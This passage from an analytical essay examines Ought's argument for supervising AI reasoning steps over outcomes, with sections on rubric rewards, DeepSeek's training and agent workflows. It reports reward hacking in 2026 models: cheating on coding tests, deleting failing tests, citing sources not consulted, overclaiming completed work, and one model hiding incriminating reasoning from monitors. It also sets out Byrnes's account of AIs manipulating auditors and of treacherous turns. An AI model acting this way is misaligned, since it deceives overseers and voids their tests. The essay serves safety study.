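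Another option is to make the final result easier to grade. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, although someone or something must still decide which choice is right. More often, developers write a rubric, a list of things a good answer to a particular question should do. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If all the criteria describe desirable things, the reward is

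*R* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents this way on their final reports, with smaller rewards for format, for the quality of citations and for searching enough. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies rubrics to research plans, so that nobody has to carry out the research to score them. Stuhlmüller guessed in a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, that the large labs make heavy use of rubrics on final output and do little to evaluate the process behind it.

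Rubrics have a mixed record as replacements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of rubric criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

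The likely reason is that it is much easier to list in a rubric what an answer should contain than all the ways it might go wrong. In the rubrics the researchers analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. They did not show that this imbalance caused the decline, and the panel was made up of models, not doctors. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline in clinical consultation, where the trained model wrote four times as much as before. In dialogue and writing, the same kind of training produced answers that judges preferred even without a rubric. So rubrics can replace outcomes for some open-ended work, but medicine, where a fluent answer may be false, is so far not a good example.

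### Judgment above the steps

Rubrics also bear on whether people can reduce long tasks to short ones. A rubric breaks the judging of an answer into small questions, much as Ought's factored evaluation did. In the medical experiment, the judge got most of the small questions right, but the total score still favored worse answers. The problem was which questions had been chosen and how much each counted. Ought could fairly answer that these were poor decompositions, and that a rubric leaves the writing of the answer as one opaque step, but the result still shows that getting the small questions right guarantees little about the overall judgment.

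In his April 2026 update, Stuhlmüller considers three possible responses to uneven progress. The first is to apply what AI already does well, such as programming, where it matters most; perhaps important institutions mainly lack good dashboards. The second is to reduce hard-to-verify tasks to easy-to-verify ones. The third is to support hard tasks in other ways, such as new schemes for people and AI to work together or different training methods. He wrote that Elicit was increasingly taking the second approach by breaking tasks into parts, checking where claims come from, and testing whether they are consistent.

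Stuhlmüller thought this best suited health economics, in which drug companies estimate how cost-effective their drugs are. The work combines clinical studies with economic models, patients' records and indirect comparisons between treatments, and it is hard to tell how well someone has done it. The field is not an ideal test of Ought's argument, as he partly acknowledged. The estimates rest on clinical data, whereas decisions about AI governance have no such data. Much of the job is also persuading authorities that a drug is worth its price, and persuasion was one of the abilities Ought had worried AI would acquire too easily.

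In a June interview on The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz asked Stuhlmüller whether there is something beyond the individual steps. A biologist may know which genes are active in a cell, he said, and still not know what the tissue will do. Labenz suspected that big decisions, such as which drug to develop first, are similar.

Stuhlmüller's answer depended on what the reduction was for. If the small checks are used as a training reward, they have to be very good, because training will strongly favor outputs that exploit any weakness in them. But each check is useful by itself if the aim is only to judge how far to trust an existing model. For example, one check could test whether the model's claims contradict one another, and another whether it reaches the same conclusion when the question is broken down differently. He thought this kind of checking was fairly tractable, but that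 reducing something like company strategy entirely to formally verifiable parts was "a much rougher prospect".

That is a real retreat from the 2022 argument. Ought had called reducing long tasks to short ones "the fundamental problem to solve", and wanted to train models on the short tasks. Consistency checks find some errors but don't establish that an answer is correct, since a set of claims can be consistent and still wrong. The premise that long tasks reduce to short ones is still the most disputed part of Ought's case. Later measurements show gains from decomposition on particular tasks, but nobody has shown a complete reduction of a task like setting policy or company strategy.

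Stuhlmüller's best example of a task that does depend on process is the more modest one of asking whether any paper in the literature refutes a claim. If the model answers no, the answer itself contains no evidence that it is right. The evidence has to come from a search that would have found such a paper if it existed. Other results can be checked without knowing how they were produced. Someone who asks for a program that passes certain tests, for example, can simply run the tests.

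A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a refuting paper exists, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that one exists is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* is one half, a thorough search with *s* = 0.9 lowers the probability to about 9%, while a careless one with *s* = 0.2 lowers it only to about 44%. Both searches end with "no such paper found", so the reader can tell them apart only by knowing how the model searched.

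Developers could still train the search on outcomes, by collecting claims that a known paper refutes and rewarding the model for finding the paper. But a reader couldn't tell from such training whether the model searched properly this time. Stuhlmüller described asking several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many papers it had analyzed, a model would reply that it had not done all 100. He would like answers to come with certificates of reasoning, which let a reader check that the right reasoning was done, but he considers them badly underdeveloped outside mathematics. However the developer trained the model, a reader of a literature search needs such a certificate, which could be a record of the queries, the papers found and the reason for rejecting each one.

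## The argument that supervising process prevents gaming

Ought's other reason for supervising process applies even to tasks with plenty of data on outcomes. Ought expected capable AI systems to start gaming the measures that developers train them on, by scoring well without doing what each measure is meant to track. It argued that a system made of well-understood parts might avoid this, and called the idea "safety by construction".

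### How the argument works

Nobody knows how to turn a goal like "avoid side effects we would dislike if we understood them" into a formula, so developers train models on proxies they can compute, such as users' ratings, a company's revenue or the number of tests a program passes. These proxies don't fully separate good results from results that only seem good.

The difference does little harm when systems are weak. A model trained on customers' ratings mostly learns to be helpful, because helping is the easiest way to get a good rating. But training favors anything that raises the score, and a more capable system has more ways to raise it. Ought's examples were compromising sensors and corrupting institutions. Ought wrote that if such methods are easier than doing the job, AI systems will eventually use them, which could lead to an AI takeover. In 2022, Ought saw this as mostly a future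 problem, because AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics.

Developers can make cheating harder, for instance with a stricter grader or a better-protected test machine. Ought's argument works only if these defenses eventually fail. That is plausible, because a capable system has to find only one loophole that the developer did not anticipate, but Ought did not argue the point at length.

Its remedy was to give every part of a system a known role and to judge the part only on that role. Suppose part *i* has weights *w*ᵢ, *O* is the score for the final result, and *S*ᵢ is a judge's score for part *i*'s own output. The two kinds of training then change the part in different ways:

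end-to-end training: new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ + *η* × (∂*O*/∂*w*ᵢ)

local supervision: new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ + *η* × (∂*S*ᵢ/∂*w*ᵢ)

The sign is a plus here because a higher score is better, whereas a lower loss is.

In a literature review, part *i* might pick extracts from papers, and *O* might be readers' rating of the finished summary. If readers enjoy striking findings, end-to-end training pushes the extractor toward striking passages, relevant or not. Under local supervision, a judge compares each extract with the question, and readers' enjoyment has no effect on the extractor.

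This removes the pressure to game *O*, but *S*ᵢ is also a proxy, so the extractor can still learn to pick passages that merely look relevant to the judge. The argument therefore works only if people can judge the small jobs much more accurately than the large one. They probably can for the placebo question, but not for a proposed plan.

Besides a change in training, Ought wanted the system's builders to have an argument, before anyone ran it, for why each component would do its job well. Alternatively, a component could be built and validated by another that the builders already understood. Ought concluded only that with such a system "we may be able to avoid this failure mode".

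### Less room for hidden aims

Even a perfect measure would not rule out inner alignment failure, in which a trained model pursues aims other than those its developers trained it for. Such a model could do well on every test because doing so temporarily serves its own aims. Ought's answer was to allow each model very little unobserved reasoning.

Ought thought inner alignment failures were most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge from people, on the scale of whole new branches of science they can't follow. Building up that knowledge takes a lot of computation that people can't inspect and somewhere to store the results. Task decomposition restricts both. For example, a model might read one paragraph, return the phrases that mention a placebo along with a confidence level, and then start afresh on the next paragraph. It would have little chance to work out a plan and could store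 one only in its answers, which people can read.

Ought saw this as complementary to proposals for getting models to reveal what they know, and to interpretability research, such as Chris Olah's, which tries to find out what the computations inside a network do. The better people are at decomposition, the less they depend on either one working.

The protection weakens as the steps get larger. It is incomplete even when they are small, because it limits what a model can work out during a step but not what training has already stored in its weights. A large language model that looks for placebos also has everything it learned from the web about deception. Ought claimed only that supervising process would lower the risk.

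### What Ought's critics asked in August 2022

In August 2022, Ought took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about risks from AI. Yonatan Cale, a software developer, asked why Ought thought its work "won't kill us all". He wrote that an AI that can plan its way through complicated, vague problems was exactly what people feared.

Stuhlmüller replied that the danger is an AI that has this ability when nobody knows how to point it at the right goals. He referred Cale to an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra arguing that, without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover. He said her argument assumes end-to-end training on a feedback signal, usually people's evaluations. Such a signal can't distinguish a model with the right intent from one that fakes it during training.

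Ought's alternative was what he called "interpretability-by-construction". Developers would build larger systems from smaller models that they know are doing the right thing, instead of training one large model and then trying to discover what it has learned. They would trust these systems mainly because of reasoning done in advance, and only secondarily because the systems had performed well.

Cale doubted that the parts would be safe. He asked why, if human feedback or limits on computing power were enough to align an opaque part, they shouldn't be used to align an entire opaque AI. Stuhlmüller said parts have two advantages. They are smaller, so they are less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and researchers can study their insides more easily. Their tasks are also better specified, which makes it easier to collect feedback on cases like those the part will handle in use and to search deliberately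 for its failures.

This reasonably explains why parts are easier, since an AI that does everything has neither advantage, but it doesn't show that the parts will be aligned. Ratings of a small step can't distinguish good intent from faking any better than ratings of a large one, so the argument depends on the model being too limited to fake well. The plan also starts from models that people "know" are doing the right thing, which is what Cale questioned. GPT-3, which Ought had been using to answer questions from abstracts, was neither small nor well understood.

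Stuhlmüller conceded that Ought would probably always use some end-to-end training. "It's ML's magic juice, after all," he wrote, but he added that using less of it would still help.

Cale also worried that the collection of parts might become extremely effective at whatever task people gave it, but in a way they didn't intend. Nobody in the session replied to this directly, although it is arguably the harder problem. Suppose a company asks a process-based system for the cheapest way to reduce complaints. One step lists the options, another estimates what each would cost, and a third ranks them. The top-ranked option could well be to hide the complaints form, even if every step was done correctly, because the request itself was flawed.

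Ought could answer that this system at least leaves a readable list of options, so a person who reads it will see what went wrong. That is an advantage over a network that produces only a recommendation. But someone has to look at the whole plan, because checking the cost estimates one by one would not reveal the problem.

Cale also asked why, if Elicit was safe because it only gave advice, people couldn't build an ordinary artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and only ask it for advice. Stuhlmüller agreed that this would not work. He wrote that there is little difference between giving advice and taking action for an AGI, so Ought's long-term case for safety did not rely on that distinction. A system that people consult on every important decision can steer events through its answers. He instead defended the focus on advice by arguing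 that better reasoning could help people manage the period before AGI arrives.

Cale asked whether good general reasoning could also be used to plan things like military robots. Stuhlmüller agreed that misuse was a concern but thought it would be easier to address than alignment, because it resembles problems people already deal with. Ought could monitor and restrict how people used its tools. Misuse is separate from gaming, since a system can do exactly what its user wants and still cause harm.

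### Whether a modular system is easier to predict

All of this assumes that people can understand a system better when it consists of understandable parts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ought's post doubted this. The commenter would expect to predict a machine learning system's behavior and failures fairly well if told that it had been optimized for a particular outcome in a particular environment, but would find it harder to predict an equally good program made of thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen to break them, but it is probably easier to generate such inputs automatically for the learned system, and so to guard against them. People's limited time for supervision might then be better spent on specifying the outcome well than on improving a complicated process.

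Large processes are more fragile than small ones. If a process has 1,000 steps that each work 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that every step works is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A process of that size needs more steps to catch errors, which make it even larger.

But knowing what a system was optimized for is most useful when conditions stay the same. Another commenter pointed out that a system optimized only for its results on a set of training cases may not behave as desired on others, which should worry its operators even if they don't care about catastrophes. And if a system has learned to game its measure, someone who knows the measure can predict that it will score well but can't predict much about how. In a program with thousands of lines, a person can at least find the line that went wrong.

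### When the judge can be fooled

People who judge steps can be fooled, just as people who judge results can. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes examined this problem in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He was analyzing Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, which doesn't restrict opaque processing, so only some of his findings apply to Ought's version.

Byrnes described two ways an AI might become dangerous. It might do something slightly manipulative or power-seeking without anyone noticing, and get a better score as a result. Training would then reinforce the behavior, and over time the AI would do it more boldly and skillfully. Or it might behave perfectly throughout training and then turn on people later, because it had been planning toward some other goal all along. This is usually called a treacherous turn.

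Karnofsky's scheme, in which auditors judge a proposed step before anyone carries it out, addresses the gradual kind of danger. The auditors check only a small fraction of proposals, and training uses their judgment to adjust only the thinking the AI has done since its previous proposal. What happens afterwards never affects the training, so an AI that gains influence by sending an email can't be rewarded for gaining it. Byrnes concluded that this solves the gradual problem.

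He also agreed that it trains the AI to make proposals look better to auditors than they are. At first the AI would explain clearly why it proposed a step. He expected these explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and even to include disinformation where the auditors couldn't check. Karnofsky replied that this is not the kind of bad habit that leads to an AI catastrophe, and Byrnes was inclined to agree. The AI learns to manipulate auditors into giving high marks, which is much less bad than manipulating them into helping it escape.

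That reply is less comforting for a research assistant, because a literature review that misleads its auditor fails at its only purpose, even though it won't lead to an AI takeover.

Byrnes was more pessimistic about treacherous turns. To come up with good proposals after hours of unobserved thought, an AI has to learn to plan, invent strategies, notice its own confusion and predict what its auditors will like. These are most of the abilities it would need to carry out a plan of its own. It may also come to care about the long-term future. Auditors approve steps they expect to turn out well, so predicting how things will turn out helps the AI predict what they will approve. As long as caring about the future helps with the next audit, training reinforces it. Caring about the future might conflict with winning approval only in a situation unlike anything in training, and by then a correction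 could be too late. Karnofsky suggested that training on outcomes might be worse in this respect, which Byrnes thought possible.

Byrnes largely accepted that keeping steps small, the case that matters most for Ought, makes them safe. He wrote that if each step involves only a little opaque processing, he stops worrying about treacherous turns but starts to doubt that the AI can get much useful work done.

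His examples of how such supervision can make an AI less capable are about audits. In one, an AI designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't know. Because the AI is trying only to pass the audit, the auditor has to be able to pick this proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones as the one that moves the project forward, not just find it sensible. To do that, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

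Requests for information are even harder to judge. In another example, the AI says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and proposes buying the official standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so training rewards requests that seem informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones that clear up the AI's confusion. This kind of supervision also rules out good actions that people can't understand in advance. Byrnes mentions move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing in AlphaGo's style.

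Ought's design avoids the problem with the bolt supplier on small steps such as the placebo question, but not on the step of choosing subtasks. A literature review can perhaps follow much the same plan every time, but the design of a new airplane can't.

Byrnes assumed that future AI would use reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world, roughly as he thinks a human brain does during its lifetime. He warned that his conclusions might not hold for language models. He also worried that there were good counterarguments he had not tried hard enough to find.

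### Whether models do game their measures

AI systems now game metrics well enough to cause trouble for the people who test them. Farquhar and colleagues saw a model do this in their 2025 coding experiment, and by 2026 leading models were behaving similarly on tests of their ability.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any publicly tested model before it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the high figure came from counting those attempts as successes. Leaving them out meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not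 consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had described this kind of behavior in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reports that the model cheated less often than the company's earlier models on impossible coding problems, which a model can only appear to solve by cheating. It still cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% of the time when it was instructed not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card. The summary also lists other shortcuts, including deleting failing tests instead of fixing them and citing sources the model had not consulted. Anthropic saw no clear deceptive actions unrelated to the task at hand and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. This looks like gaming of the measure, as Ought predicted, rather than the hidden long-term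 aims of an inner alignment failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) distinguishes thinking about a measure from gaming it. In "verbalized metagaming", a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for is metagaming, and starts gaming if she then looks for the answer key. Forkast reports that OpenAI had found more verbalized metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, on both evaluation and training tasks.

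GPT-6 Astra seems to be an improvement on Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI credited changes at several stages of training, from the mix of text in pretraining to the grading in reinforcement learning. The result counts somewhat against Ought's expectation that gaming would get worse as models became more capable. At least for now, developers can reduce bad behavior by training differently, without rebuilding their models out of small, separately judged steps.

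The improvement is hard to interpret, however, because OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers pushed it to. OpenAI stressed that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall to break safety and security rules. But it also warned that a model isn't necessarily reliable in other settings just because no failures have been observed. Fewer flags could mean that a model games its measures less, but could also partly mean that it does so less visibly.

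Ought hoped to limit hidden reasoning. People can read Astra's long chain of thought, but it may not match the reasoning inside the network, as Uesato and colleagues had warned about written steps in general. Ought's small steps would have made such text less important, because a judge could check each short answer directly against the paragraph it came from.

The evidence from these models supports Ought's premise that capable systems will game measures of their results. It is much less informative about the remedy, because one model's cheating rate can't show how often a process-based system would have cheated on the same work. The closest thing to a test is still the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the gaming did not appear when they trained each step only on its own score. That task had two steps, and the researchers could reliably score both.

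## Whether process-based systems could compete with end-to-end training

Supervising process can make AI safer only if developers do it, and they may not if end-to-end training gives better results. Ought described the choice as a race between two attractors, meaning ways of building systems that, once common, tend to stay common or spread. It thought process-based and outcome-based systems were both attractors to some degree, because entrenched designs are hard to move away from, but that this lock-in "applies much more to outcome-based systems".

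### How tuning on one score changes the parts

Developers might start with a system whose parts have clear jobs and then train it end to end on one overall score. The score improves, but soon nobody can interpret any part by itself.

Suppose a system predicts how much a treatment will help by multiplying two numbers:

prediction = *q* × *e*

The system multiplies *e*, the improvement that a paper reports, by *q*, a network's estimate of the probability that the study is sound. For a typical study, *e* is 10 points and *q* is 0.9, so the system predicts an improvement of 9 points. But reported improvements are exaggerated, and the real improvement averages 7.2 points. End-to-end training can't change *e*, so it corrects the prediction by lowering *q* to 0.72.

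The prediction is now right, but *q* is no longer the probability that the study is sound, and anyone who reads it that way will distrust good studies. If a developer later changes *e* to 8 to correct for exaggeration, the original *q* would give exactly 7.2, but the tuned *q* gives 5.76. Correcting one part has made the whole system worse, and the easiest remedy is to tune everything on the overall score again. This may be one reason why outcome-based designs are hard to abandon, although Ought did not spell out a mechanism.

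Ought expected strong pressure to eventually tune most digital systems end-to-end. It thought the pressure would be weaker if people got better at building process-based systems.

### A system that rejects such tuning

Ought also imagined an advanced process-based system that protects its own structure:

1. One part of the system suggests each action and explains why it would be good for the system.
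2. This part may suggest changing some weights just because the change improves overall results on some measure, even though it makes the system less modular.
3. Another part looks for errors in the suggestion and its reasoning before they matter.
4. This evaluator weighs the costs and benefits and rejects the change, because each component must keep a clear role that makes sense independently of the overall goal.

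In the example, the evaluator would refuse to lower *q*, since nobody had learned anything new about whether the study was sound.

Ought had doubts about this story. It applies only to individual systems, so it doesn't stop a competitor from building an outcome-based one. It also needs a fairly sharp line between parts that have a clear job of their own and parts that don't. That line is hard to maintain because training usually works by small changes. Lowering *q* from 0.90 to 0.89 barely affects its meaning, but if an evaluator accepts every change of that size, *q* will eventually reach 0.72.

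Ivan Vendrov raised a more basic objection on LessWrong. He agreed that such a rule would keep a system process-based, but asked why the system's maintainers would add it when they face strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. Ought's story explains how a system could follow the rule, but not why its owners would want it to. Elsewhere, the post mentions that future norms and laws might give them a reason by favoring process-based systems, perhaps as algorithmic transparency laws already do.

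Vendrov thought modular systems were more likely to win because their parts are cheap to reuse. To build a robotic arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements. It could also combine a generic vision network with a generic action network, linked by a shared way of representing objects. Many other companies could use the same two networks and split the cost of training them. If *n* applications share networks that cost *M* to train, and each application runs *u* times, the costs per application are

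end-to-end system: *E* + *u* × *c*

modular system: *M*/*n* + *u* × *d*

where *E* is the cost of training one end-to-end network, and *c* and *d* are the costs of running each system once. The modular system is cheaper if the saving on training, *E* − *M*/*n*, exceeds any extra cost of running it, *u* × (*d* − *c*). Vendrov accordingly limited his claim to conditions in which training costs more than use.

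He pointed out that hardly anyone outside the largest companies was training language models from scratch. He was right about the economics of reuse, but companies now mostly share general-purpose language models, which are large, opaque networks trained for many jobs at once. These models can be reused cheaply without anyone understanding how they work.

### The bitter lesson

Ought knew that its approach went against the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But as computing gets cheaper, far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Building in knowledge helps at first,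 but then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that assume very little about images do much better than earlier methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

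Ought called this history "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". It conceded that structured systems for vision and language were much worse than end-to-end ones, and that nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Ought believed researchers there preferred outcome-based methods even when those methods worked worse.

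Ought nevertheless considered process-based systems to be ahead in 2022, because most systems used little machine learning, and mainly for small steps such as ranking search results. This counts nearly all ordinary software as process-based, so it is weak evidence of how people would build the most capable AI. Ought hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback would change researchers' tastes.

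Two things limit how far Sutton's bitter lesson counts against Ought. First, all his examples have results that are easy to score, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, whereas Ought cared most about tasks without such scores. Second, a process-based system can also use a lot of computing power. On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz recalled that one of Elicit's principles was to let users buy better results by paying for more computation, which he called almost a restatement of the bitter lesson. The lesson counts more against Ought when people decide in advance how to break a task down, because they then build in their own idea of how to think.

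### Reasoning from final answers alone

The competition between process-based systems and end-to-end training changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI has not published its full training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which showed how capable a model could become without anyone judging its reasoning steps.

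DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule gave a reward for a correct final answer, or for a program that passed its tests, and an equal reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training program then compared each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the others in its group:

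*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all 16 attempts have the right format but only four have the right answer, *A*ᵢ is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each of the others. Training makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any false starts the model later abandoned, and everything in the wrong attempts less likely, including any good steps.

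This signal is crude, but it worked very well. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers got longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being taught to. DeepSeek had left out human demonstrations because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. In 2022, a commenter on Ought's post had similarly worried that a fixed process would limit a model's creativity.

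R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the right language. The reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. So a developer under strong competitive pressure accepted a small loss of performance for readability, which is a mild exception to Vendrov's objection. But the reward did not depend on whether any step in the reasoning was correct.

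### Why DeepSeek gave up on rewarding steps

OpenAI's 2023 results with process supervision were the sort of success Ought had hoped would change researchers' tastes, but DeepSeek tried the method while developing R1 and dropped it for three reasons. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, since models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Third, when a trained model judges the steps, the model in training learns to exploit its flaws, and retraining the judge takes a lot of resources and complicates the rest of the training process.

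DeepSeek found that such judges were good at choosing among finished answers and at guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It also failed to get lasting improvement from breaking answers into smaller parts and searching over them, much as AlphaGo searched over moves. It added that these failures did not mean the approaches couldn't produce good reasoning models.

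DeepSeek found that models learn to game trained judges of final answers as well as trained judges of steps, so it used neither for reasoning problems. It did use trained judges for general questions, such as requests for help with writing. But it used the ones based on people's preferences only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them risked gaming. Outcomes were attractive because a rule could check them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), explaining R1's design, says that this kind of checking makes step-level judges unnecessary, and that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

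Later results were more favorable to step-level rewards. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model in three ways. Its overall accuracy was 48.3% with rewards for final answers, 49.3% with rewards for steps, and 53.3% with both. The figure for steps alone comes from before the model began to game the rewards. Adding checkable final answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable for 500 steps. The team proposes valuing a solution by its weakest step instead of adding up the rewards for all its steps, so a model can't make up for one bad step with many easy ones.

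*VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Rewards for final answers are hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Rewards for individual steps are more informative, but they come from trained models that can be biased and gamed. Cheng and colleagues found that the two work best together, so developers may not have to choose between them, at least in mathematics.

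Training on outcomes can even produce a model that judges steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model read a solution, reason about it, mark each step as right or wrong, and then predict whether the solution was correct. Only the final prediction earned a reward. Checking the steps carefully makes that prediction more accurate, so the model learned to check them too. A model with 4 billion parameters did this well after training on only about 3,200 solutions. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had similarly found that their reward model trained on final answers agreed with people's judgments of steps. This removes much of the cost of process supervision, but people who rely on such a judge are trusting a model that nobody directly trained to judge steps.

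### How developers train models in 2026

By 2026, developers were training leading models on many kinds of results, and less often on simple right or wrong answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions. Each expert learns first from good examples in its field, then from reinforcement learning with reward models designed around that field's criteria for success. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate all the experts. This model writes its own responses, and training moves its next-word predictions closer to an expert's.

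Vendrov had expected specialized parts to remain in use because they were efficient. DeepSeek found specialization useful during training and then merged the specialists into one network. The final model gets feedback on every word, but that feedback comes from specialists trained on results, so it doesn't measure how well each step does its job.

According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use rubric-like criteria in their training or data preparation. DeepSeek uses a reward model that writes out its evaluations for hard-to-verify tasks, and GLM-5's criteria for conversation include creativity and coherence. The survey warns that developers often document these practices only partially.

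Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, has used training on results to train a model to decompose tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how one model in Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator, divides large tasks among as many as 100 other agents, which can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach the orchestrator when to create an agent and what to assign it, and penalized it for starting agents that didn't speed up the work. Kimi's plans may be readable, but by Ought's standard this is still supervision of outcomes, because the orchestrator learned from how well its plans turned out.

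Much less is public about how American companies train their models. In June 2026, Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that "all the models are outcome trained", which implies that the ones Elicit uses are too.

### Structure around the models

Stuhlmüller added that people were trying to patch the resulting problems "one level up", by controlling what models do after training. The clearest example is dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released in late May 2026 for Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude writes a short program for a task, and the program starts other agents, gives each a narrow job and combines their results.

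Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) justifies this with three failures that become more likely when Claude works on a long task by itself. It may declare the job done early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to check them. It also gradually loses track of the original goal, especially when it has to summarize earlier work to make room for more. A workflow can give each of the 50 items to a separate agent and have other agents try to refute the findings.

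Much of this resembles what Ought proposed. Anthropic says in its documentation that a workflow "moves the plan into code", and users can read the program before it runs, edit it and run it again. Unlike a promise from the model, the program ensures that every item gets an agent. But the agents are still large opaque models, and each may do a lot of unobserved reasoning. The checking also happens when people use the models and doesn't change how Anthropic trains them. Workflows often cost more because they use many agents, and Anthropic recommends them for complex, valuable tasks rather than every task. It gives examples of their benefits but no measurements.

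Ought was willing to accept a little outcome-based optimization in largely process-based systems. Workflows are instead largely outcome-based, because a fairly small readable program directs very large models trained on outcomes.

### Whether readable steps correct errors

Even reasoning models still write their reasoning in words. In principle, a network could instead use "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into text. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that, given the record of end-to-end training, he would have expected neuralese to be more successful by now. Many people had tried it, and he hoped none would succeed.

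His explanation was that using discrete words corrects errors. If someone pronounces a word slightly wrong, the listener still recognizes it, so the mistake doesn't carry forward. He thought this was roughly why computers are digital rather than analog.

Correcting errors at each step can greatly reduce the final error. Suppose each step passes on a number with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. Without correction, the errors accumulate, and the typical error after *n* steps is 0.1 × √*n*, or about 3.2 after 1,000 steps. Now suppose that only whole numbers are allowed and each step rounds to the nearest one. An error then survives only if it exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations. The chance of that happening even once in 1,000 steps is about 0.06%.

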